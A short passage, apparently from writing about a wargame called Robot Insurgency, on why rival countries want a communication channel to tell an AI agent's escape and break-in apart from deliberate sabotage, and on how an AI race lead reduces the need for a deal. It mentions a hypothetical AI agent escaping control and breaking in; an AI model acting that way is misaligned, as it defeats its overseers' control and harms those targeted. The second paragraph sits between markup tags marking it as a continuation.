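Players in Robot Insurgency wished they had a working communication channel. Such a channel would probably be most useful for preventing war by mistake, because officials could use it to explain that an escaped AI agent was behind a break-in and offer evidence. It would be less useful after deliberate sabotage, because the attacker could use it to deny responsibility.

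As long as both countries think they might lose, each has a reason to accept limits that would protect it. Once one is far ahead, as America is in AI 2027's race ending, it has much less need for a deal.
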